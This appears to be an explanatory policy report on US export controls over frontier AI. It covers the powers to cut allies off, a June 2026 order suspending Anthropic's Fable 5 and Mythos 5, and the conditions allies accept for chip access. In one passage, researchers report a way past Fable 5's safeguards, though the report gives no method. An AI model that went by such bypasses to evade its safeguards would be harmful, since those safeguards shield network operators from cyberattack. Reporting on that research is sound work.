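# Promises not to cut allies off from AI: trusted-partner arrangements in export controls

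## What is being promised, and what can a supplier state switch off?

Trusted-partner arrangements are proposed bargains between friendly governments over the supply of artificial intelligence. The supplier state, whose law governs the export of the technology, is in most cases the United States. It limits its own power to withdraw AI from a recognised ally, a state it has formally accepted as eligible for assured access. In return, the ally accepts export conditions: it secures its data centres, screens their users, limits re-export, and may have to match the supplier's controls on third countries. The ally can then build public services on foreign AI with less fear of suddenly losing them, and the supplier gets help preventing diversion, the passing of controlled technology to a user or country that is not allowed to have it.

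Allies want a promise of continued access to AI because most of them will import it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argued in April 2026 that every country except the United States and China already lacks the capital, energy, chips and talent to build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. If he is right, the other countries must buy AI from abroad, and they need to know what the seller's government can take back.

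Serious proposals would let the United States keep some power to impose cutoffs. A cutoff is a government order, or a measure with the same effect, that ends access to AI technology already in use or under contract. The fullest proposal, Chavez's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), would still let the United States act against an ally for listed reasons such as diversion or the theft of a model. It would protect only allies that meet their own commitments, and only systems whose failure would harm the public. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) similarly aims to make revocation "an emergency safeguard rather than a routine instrument of leverage."

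A promise not to cut allies off is contentious mainly because it reduces the supplier's leverage. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described three camps in Washington's debate on AI exports. One would keep the best technology within a small club of allies, one would spread American technology as fast as possible, and one would trade access for concessions. A government could adopt any of these approaches and still keep the right to withdraw what it had sold. But the third camp has the most to lose from a promise, since a supplier that cannot withhold access has little to bargain with.

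### What keeps working after delivery

How much a supplier state can cut off depends on what it has supplied. An AI chip in a data centre in Lyon or Osaka will keep working whatever the US government decides. The government can, however, block further shipments and forbid American firms to service chips already delivered.

American law can still apply to a chip after a buyer takes physical possession of it, though. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) highlighted guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing their advanced chips "until further notice", which suggests that it thinks it could later tell them to stop.

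BIS went further in November 2026, with a rule on data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Supplying advanced chips to such a data centre now requires a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also applies when a data centre changes its use of the chips after the original export, even if their present holder had no part in the first sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." The US government cannot switch off chips already in a foreign data centre, but this threat gives it leverage because the operator will want the next generation of chips and needs US permission to get them.

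With cloud computing the ally holds less, because the provider runs the machines, accounts, encryption and updates. If the US government orders the provider to drop a customer, the order overrides their contract. Switching to a European-owned provider offers only limited protection because, as Chavez points out, that provider may also depend on American chips, software, models or technical support, and a US order can stop any of these.

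A supplier state has the most control over hosted access, in which customers use a model that stays on the provider's computers. The June 2026 order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and within hours the company had withdrawn its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer in the world. The Chicago Policy Review compares this with arms sales: a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it, while the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and who may use it. The supplier state can therefore have the provider slow the service, remove a capability or monitor users more closely without ending access altogether.

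By contrast, anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer. Just Security notes that an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions and modify it for malicious ends. The same fact reassures an ally, because the supplier can refuse to release weights but cannot recall them once they are released.

Allies seldom get the weights of the most capable models. Customers of a hosted model send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers do publish the weights of some models, but Leicht judges that these are usually a generation behind the frontier. An ally with a copy of the weights also needs chips to run it, and the copy does not improve over time. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put certain model weights on the control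 list. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, and BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026. Commerce could still try to control weights by other means.

A system at any layer that stops receiving security patches and new versions does not fail immediately, but it becomes less safe and less useful, which is why Chavez counts the loss of updates as a form of cutoff. When the United States banned the products of the Russian security firm Kaspersky, it treated updates as something to switch off separately and let American users keep receiving them for a time.

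### The two legal powers

The first of the two powers is export control, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce can require a licence (government permission) before anyone supplies a controlled item. It can attach the requirement to a destination, a use or a class of user. Under existing rules quoted by Chavez, it can also revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

Agencies normally impose new controls by publishing a rule, but BIS can act faster by using an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and that BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. Allied governments have no role in the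 procedure and may first hear of a letter from the company that received it.

Export controls can also depend on nationality. Under the "deemed export" rule, a firm that shows controlled source code to a Dutch engineer in California is treated as having exported it to the Netherlands. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The June order covered all foreign nationals wherever they were, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so Americans lost access too.

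Whether using a hosted model counts as an export is in dispute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the older position to a 2009 BIS opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014, that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use its computers remotely without giving them code or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrows that position for rented computing power but does not abandon it. In June, by contrast, Commerce treated access to a model as an export, an approach that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel.

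Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a person who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights, design or code. Commerce might answer that a rival can train a copy of a model on its replies to huge numbers of questions, a practice known as distillation. The essay questions whether this is enough, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the rules exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead argue that some individual answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would explicitly extend export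 controls to remote access.

Doubts about whether the order was lawful should give an ally little comfort, because Anthropic complied the same evening. A customer sued eleven days later, and a week after that the order was no longer in force, well before a court was likely to rule on it.

The second power is sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the President can use after declaring a national emergency. Once the Treasury Department names a person or body, American firms may no longer do business with them. In some ways sanctions reach further than export controls. The Harvard essay points out that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services, so there is less room to argue over whether a service is an export. However, the government may not use the statute to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include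 a model's answers. Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

For allies, the practical difference is that sanctions generally have a named target, while an export control can attach to a product and so affect countries that Washington did not have in mind, as happened in June. A promise never to sanction an ally would not have helped then. An assurance (a supplier's promise about future access, in whatever form) has to cover both statutes to be of much use.

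### Cutoff and access to data

European complaints about American technology often confuse the power to shut off a service with the power to obtain data. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that "nobody" should have "a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. At the same press conference she singled out the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities compel an American provider to hand over data it holds abroad but does not deal with shutting off services.

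Chavez calls the power to cut off service the kill switch and the power to demand data the long arm. The long arm also includes Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government require providers to help it secretly watch foreigners overseas. The two powers rest on different laws and call for different defences. If a customer encrypts its stored data and keeps the key, an order to produce that data yields only scrambled files, but encryption does not keep a service running. Chavez wants Washington to make binding commitments on both powers. The exchange of assured access for export conditions covers only cutoffs, so even a perfect promise would leave an ally as exposed to American data demands as before.

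### Two meanings of "trusted partner"

The phrase "trusted partner" came into wide use in June 2026 with two meanings. The first is diplomatic. Days after the Anthropic order, leaders of the Group of Seven met at Évian in France. Diplomats described talks there, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on a plan to let selected partners use the most advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report published by GMA News. One of the diplomats said that the partners could be countries or companies. In this sense, a trusted partner is an allied state or a vetted body that is offered access.

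The other meaning comes from a domestic American scheme. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for releasing new frontier models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, then work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Lutnick used the same term on 26 June, when he let "certain trusted partners" regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

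Participants in the American scheme get early access to a new model, but no promise that access will last. The executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the United States. It is also unclear what the scheme means for allies. The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

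### Which risk the promise covers

Leicht separates three things that can go wrong for a country that imports AI. Its terms can get steadily worse, as prices rise or the full-strength version goes to someone else. Its supply can shrink, because computing power is scarce and the exporter would rather use it for training runs or customers at home. Or the exporter can cut the country off completely.

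He suggests different remedies for each threat. To guard against worse terms, a country should avoid depending on one vendor. To guard against a squeeze, it should buy from providers in several places and perhaps build some domestic computing capacity, though it can't stockpile AI as it can oil. He has only partial answers to a full cutoff, which are to keep secure domestic facilities for national-security work and to have a second-best developer among close allies to fall back on. He thinks no country could afford to eliminate this risk entirely in peacetime.

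The supplier state's promise mainly addresses this third risk, which importers can do least about on their own. It would not hold down a company's prices or require it to reserve computing power for foreigners. It also would not stop a company from limiting service for its own reasons, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites without any order from Washington.

A supplier state can reduce an ally's access to AI without cutting it off. The Chicago Policy Review predicts that the United States will keep its strongest systems at home and give allies versions that are delayed, monitored or limited, while the closest allies negotiate for better ones. If a supplier has promised only not to end the service, it can weaken the model a little each year without breaking that promise.

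## Have allies been cut off before?

Allies have lost access to American AI on a large scale once. On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers, and most users did not regain access until the department lifted its controls 18 days later. Officials wanted the models out of foreign hands for a few weeks and made no exception for allies, though they do not seem to have meant to punish them.

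### From the executive order to the shutdown

Both models descend from Mythos, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities by the time Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026. Anthropic limited the first version, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Members used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Some allies already felt shut out, and Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls foreign diplomats complaining that Glasswing had at first admitted only American participants.

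On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary framework for early access to new models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Trump specified that nothing in the framework authorised compulsory licensing of AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured that limit.

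Compulsory licensing came anyway ten days later, through the Commerce Department's export control powers. The White House text had left every agency's existing legal powers intact.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

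On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an individual licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

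One of Lutnick's legal grounds for the order was a rule on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this odd, since he applied the rule to foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military-intelligence uses worried him. He also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits the order better because it depends on the technology rather than the buyer.

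Commerce had sent "is informed" letters before, but usually to warn an exporter about particular buyers, such as those that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. Just Security calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

Anthropic shut out everybody because it could not check nationality in real time, so an exemption for allies might not have helped much. If Lutnick had exempted British and Japanese citizens, Anthropic would still have had to identify them among its users that evening.

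### Why the government acted, and what Anthropic replied

Officials feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software flaws. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks.

This is a serious argument for discretion. If a new model can expose weaknesses in government networks, officials may have only days to act. Consulting allied governments would use up that time and could spread word of the weaknesses. But the official spoke only of protecting American systems. Allied governments had their own networks to defend, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models set back their cyber capabilities.

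Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other models on the market could already do what the demonstration showed. It argued that if the government recalled models on such grounds across the industry, no developer could release anything new. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set out the procedure in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

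After the controls ended, Anthropic published test results to support its case. In these tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but the government has not published evidence against them. Officials have instead said that the company failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

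Some observers suspected another motive. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already fighting over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as partly a show of force against one company. If that is right, allies lost access partly because of a dispute they had no part in. But the dispute cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also held back an OpenAI model the same month.

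S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had told a House committee that other agencies did not review the order and were not legally required to. So the State Department, which would normally speak up for allies, had no guaranteed chance to object. Congress was asking questions within a week of the order. Rep. Liccardo's office's letter to Lutnick of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the order as a significant new use of export controls with consequences well beyond one model.

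### What allied users lost

According to Fortune (2026), Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The practical damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running throughout. A cutoff of the same length would do far more harm if public services had been using the model for a year.

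Some Glasswing members also kept Mythos Preview, the April version. Constantin names two, the industrial-security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, both American.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which Constantin counts among those the order shut out, did not yet have working access to Mythos. Anthropic had offered it access after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May, but the EU still had to set up secure arrangements for using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The order held up that offer, so a promise that protects only systems already in use would not have helped ENISA.

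The political reaction was much larger than the practical loss. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described frontier models as critical infrastructure that they needed more control over, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission called the cutoff "another wake-up call".

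Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American internet surveillance. President Obama tried to calm the public by saying the programme did not apply to US citizens. This alarmed everybody else and sent foreign customers looking for other suppliers. The June order drew the same line between Americans and foreigners. Kerry thinks it treated allies as adversaries and damaged the administration's own plan to sell American AI around the world.

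### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, while Lutnick was travelling to the G7 summit where talks on access for "trusted partners" began. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, so the product was slightly more restrictive when users everywhere got it back.

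Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on a list attached to his letter, and for their foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The listed organisations were American, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 again, but the French government's cyber-defence staff could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios.

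On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as relying on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide the next day.

The government came out of the episode with a new filter and several commitments from Anthropic. The company promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to lend staff and computing power for the government's tests, and to tell officials promptly about serious ways around its safeguards. It made none of these commitments to an ally. Anthropic presented much of this as an extension of work already under way, so the order may not have brought about all of these commitments. Still, an allied government could reasonably conclude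 that cutting off access gets results.

### What control Washington kept

Lutnick withdrew one order and gave up no power. He could send a similar letter to Anthropic or any other American developer tomorrow.

He also kept some influence without a letter. On 30 June, when no licence requirement remained, Anthropic said that it was still coordinating with the government before extending Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including those abroad, so the foreign partners still had to wait.

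ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September, more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to give it access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The EU may have caused some of the delay, since it had to arrange safeguards first. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on 3 September, so Washington was not keeping every powerful new model from its allies.

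With OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6, the government got what it wanted through a request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it wanted the company to stagger the release and begin with vetted partners only. OpenAI went along with the government's reviews but said that they were not sustainable. Such a request can be harder for an ally to deal with than an order, because there is no licence to apply for, no decision to challenge in court, and an assurance limited to formal export controls would not cover it.

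Executive Order 14409 formalizes such requests, because developers that join its framework choose their first outside users together with the government. Kerry writes that the administration started with a 90-day preview and negotiated it down to 30 days. Trump also told agencies to help critical infrastructure operators get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples but did not mention allies.

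Outsiders cannot see how the government decides which models are covered. Trump did not define the term in the order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and gave agencies until 1 August to set a threshold. The test is classified, and the finished framework has not been published. An allied health ministry planning to buy next year's model therefore cannot find out whether the NSA is likely to class it as covered.

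Secrecy has a purpose, since publishing a test of a model's ability to attack networks could help attackers. But RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which also lets regulators demand access to a model, under published powers and procedures.

The framework is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that developers could decline to take part. The June order makes that less likely because a company that refuses a preview now knows that Commerce can stop its foreign sales overnight. Agreeing may also give a company an advantage in winning government contracts. According to RUSI's analysis, developers in this position will find it hard to keep commitments to European customers.

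The US government also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It reversed the request in October 2026. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before that model's launch. The request did not threaten public services such as hospitals or power grids, but unlike the June order, it named an ally's own government body. Britain's standing as one of the closest US partners did not prevent the request.

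### A prosecutor, a bank and a satellite network

Europeans worried about dependence on American technology often cite the case of Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself.

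The US government deliberately targeted Khan, not any allied state. But most American allies belong to the court, and they saw an institution they support lose some of its working tools because the US objected to its decisions. Microsoft and Anthropic each had to decide how much to switch off. A company facing heavy penalties has good reason to switch off more than a government's order requires, which can add to the damage.

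The United States also acted against a single target, the small Zurich private bank MBaer. In February 2026 the Treasury's financial-crime office proposed to bar it from the American financial system, accusing it of moving money for clients tied to Russia and Iran. Switzerland is a friendly country but not a treaty ally, and its own regulator had already acted against the bank. The measure concerned access to dollars, not AI, but it is a useful comparison with June because the Treasury named one firm, gave its reasons, and left other Swiss banks alone.

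Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, a private American company. In September 2022, while the US government was arming Ukraine, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk has confirmed the refusal. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

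## What are allies asked to accept in return for access?

Some American conditions on AI exports apply to the companies that run data centres, which must secure their buildings, vet their staff and report who rents their machines. Companies can usually meet these conditions by spending money. Other conditions apply to governments, which may have to pass new export laws, invest in the United States or stay out of Chinese-led organisations. Meeting these may mean giving up trade with China and some control over their own foreign policy.

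The US government has put conditions on allies' access into three sets of chip rules since January 2025. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and it withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026. Only the November 2026 rule is in force.

### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, divided the world into three tiers. Companies based in 18 allied or partner economies could buy advanced chips for use there without a licence. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused a licence.

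Every other country had a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with those of the United States.

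The AI Diffusion Rule placed only ten of the European Union's 27 members in its top tier. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised the omission of Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, among others, and noted that the rule gave countries in the middle tier no path to the top one. It recommended telling governments that they could move up, but not what Washington would require in return, so that Washington kept its bargaining leverage.

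The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status" and promised a replacement. The old text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

### Securing the data centre

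The Diffusion Rule never took effect, but it is the most detailed public statement of what the US government might want from a foreign data centre. The strictest conditions applied to companies seeking "validated end user" status, which let them build beyond the country caps. With this status, a company from a middle-tier country could install up to 320,000 advanced chips in one country over two years. A company from a top-tier country could build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and top-tier countries.

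*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), reproduced in the document archive AGORA, set detailed physical security requirements. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They also had to detect tampering with the chips and have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing them.

Operators had to meet the cybersecurity standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor accredited by the American programme had to certify their compliance every year. A Polish operator already approved by Polish regulators would still have had to hire such an assessor.

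Model weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. A frontier model's weights are such a large file that stealing them over a slow enough connection takes months. If a thief could copy the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions.

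Operators also had to remove Chinese-made AI chips and advanced networking equipment from their supply chains. For a company that had built its network around Huawei equipment, this could cost more than the guards and alarms.

### Screening people and tracking chips

Guards and alarms do little to stop a customer who rents the chips legitimately and works for a Chinese laboratory. The Diffusion Rule therefore also regulated who could enter a data centre and who could use it.

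Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting. Middle-tier operators had to send BIS a list of their customers twice a year, which could be awkward for a company whose customers chose it because it was not American.

Limits on re-export applied even to the 18 closest allies, although the White House said that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to them. A French company buying chips for use in France had to certify that it would not pass them to a company based outside the top tier without BIS's permission. It also could not rent them to such a company for training the most advanced models.

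BIS could check compliance by inspecting records and visiting sites. Middle-tier applicants also had to explain how they would prove that their chips had not left the country, and the rule suggested using "ping times". A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, since network congestion can also cause delays. The test also cannot show who is using the chip, so operators would still have to screen customers.

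These checks address a real problem. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

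### Investment in the United States

In early 2026 the Trump administration considered adding a condition largely unrelated to diversion. In March, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a draft rule that would have set conditions based on how many chips a buyer wanted.

| Size of installation | Conditions under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster |
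| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment by the buyer's country in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The draft had no exempt tier of close allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips from being diverted to China, but that its worldwide reach suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies rather than security. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise its approach with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States in deals for American chips.

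A French or Japanese investment in a Texas data centre would not help keep chips in France or Japan from reaching China. A government can still defend asking for the investment because advanced chips are scarce and the seller may as well get a good price. But an ally that accepted this condition would be paying for access, and could reasonably expect something firmer than a licence that BIS can revoke without notice.

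Commerce sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March. An official said it had only been a draft. A former official told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Commerce has not rejected the idea of asking for investment.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced its interim rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent them in third countries. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to rent such companies more than a set amount of computing power.

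The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of the chips the Biden White House used as its reference, or fewer of the newer, faster ones. An operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds up the performance of data centres that share work over a network. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

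A data centre in Britain or Japan can come under the rule because of its customers, even though BIS has no particular concern about the country. The operator must find out who ultimately owns each large customer and either stay under the threshold or seek a licence.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Morrison Foerster, it also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

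The list includes countries friendly to Washington. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Singapore had signed up to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Carnegie predicted in 2025 that controls on one region would push smugglers into other regions, perhaps including Latin America, and the addition of Brazil fits that prediction. If the prediction is right, an ally with a clean record today could need licences in a few years because smugglers have moved there.

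Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the supplier files regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The US government may have granted the exemption because it trusts companies it can prosecute at home. But the exemption pushes these countries towards American cloud providers, which leaves the countries more exposed to a cutoff.

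Governments are also expected to police evasion. According to Stan, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate it and may respond by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements, or by adding those involved to its trade blacklist.

BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Other parts of the government could therefore change export conditions that an ally had negotiated with Commerce alone.

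### Matching controls on China: Dutch and Japanese equipment

The most expensive condition for some allies is to restrict their own exports to China. The Netherlands and Japan have gone furthest, because their companies make machines that advanced chip factories cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make equipment for coating, etching and cleaning the wafers.

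The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking tools to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow, since Chinese factories could otherwise replace American tools with Dutch and Japanese ones. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines, and it extended the controls a year later.

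Both countries had a lot of business at stake. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and around 40% of Tokyo Electron's. At first the companies lost only part of this business, because most older equipment remained legal to sell and Chinese factories rushed to stock up. But the controls gave China a stronger reason to develop its own machines, and any customers that ASML and Tokyo Electron lose to Chinese toolmakers may never return.

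Allies also risk retaliation from China. Three days after the Dutch government published its controls in 2023, China announced export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. The United States asked for the controls, but it has no standing obligation to compensate a Japanese carmaker that runs short of minerals as a result.

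Washington rewarded the Netherlands and Japan for their cooperation by placing them in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and exempting them when it extended its equipment controls to more foreign-made machines in December 2024. Neither benefit protected their access to AI models. Dutch and Japanese users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else in June 2026.

### Which allies have the legal power to comply?

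A willing ally may lack the legal powers to copy American controls. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, recount that on one day in December 2024 the United States blacklisted 140 companies, extended its controls on foreign-made goods and restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Each step requires a different legal power.

Most allies can restrict a product by adding it to a control list, as the Netherlands and Japan did with their chipmaking equipment. The EU's common list, however, mostly follows international agreements that require consensus, and Russia belongs to the main one. A member state may add products on public-security grounds, as the Dutch did, but its additions do not automatically bind the other 26. If Washington wants the whole EU to control a new product quickly, it may have to persuade governments one at a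 time.

Blacklisting companies is harder. The US Entity List lets the Commerce Department require licences for almost anything sent to a named company, on broad national-security or foreign-policy grounds. EU export-control law has no close equivalent. Member states can require a licence for an unlisted product if they suspect it will be used for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction, but training a powerful AI model is not one of them. The EU could instead impose sanctions on a company, but that requires a unanimous vote of its members. Japan publishes a list of foreign buyers of concern, but it too focuses on weapons. Taiwan has more freedom and added the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025.

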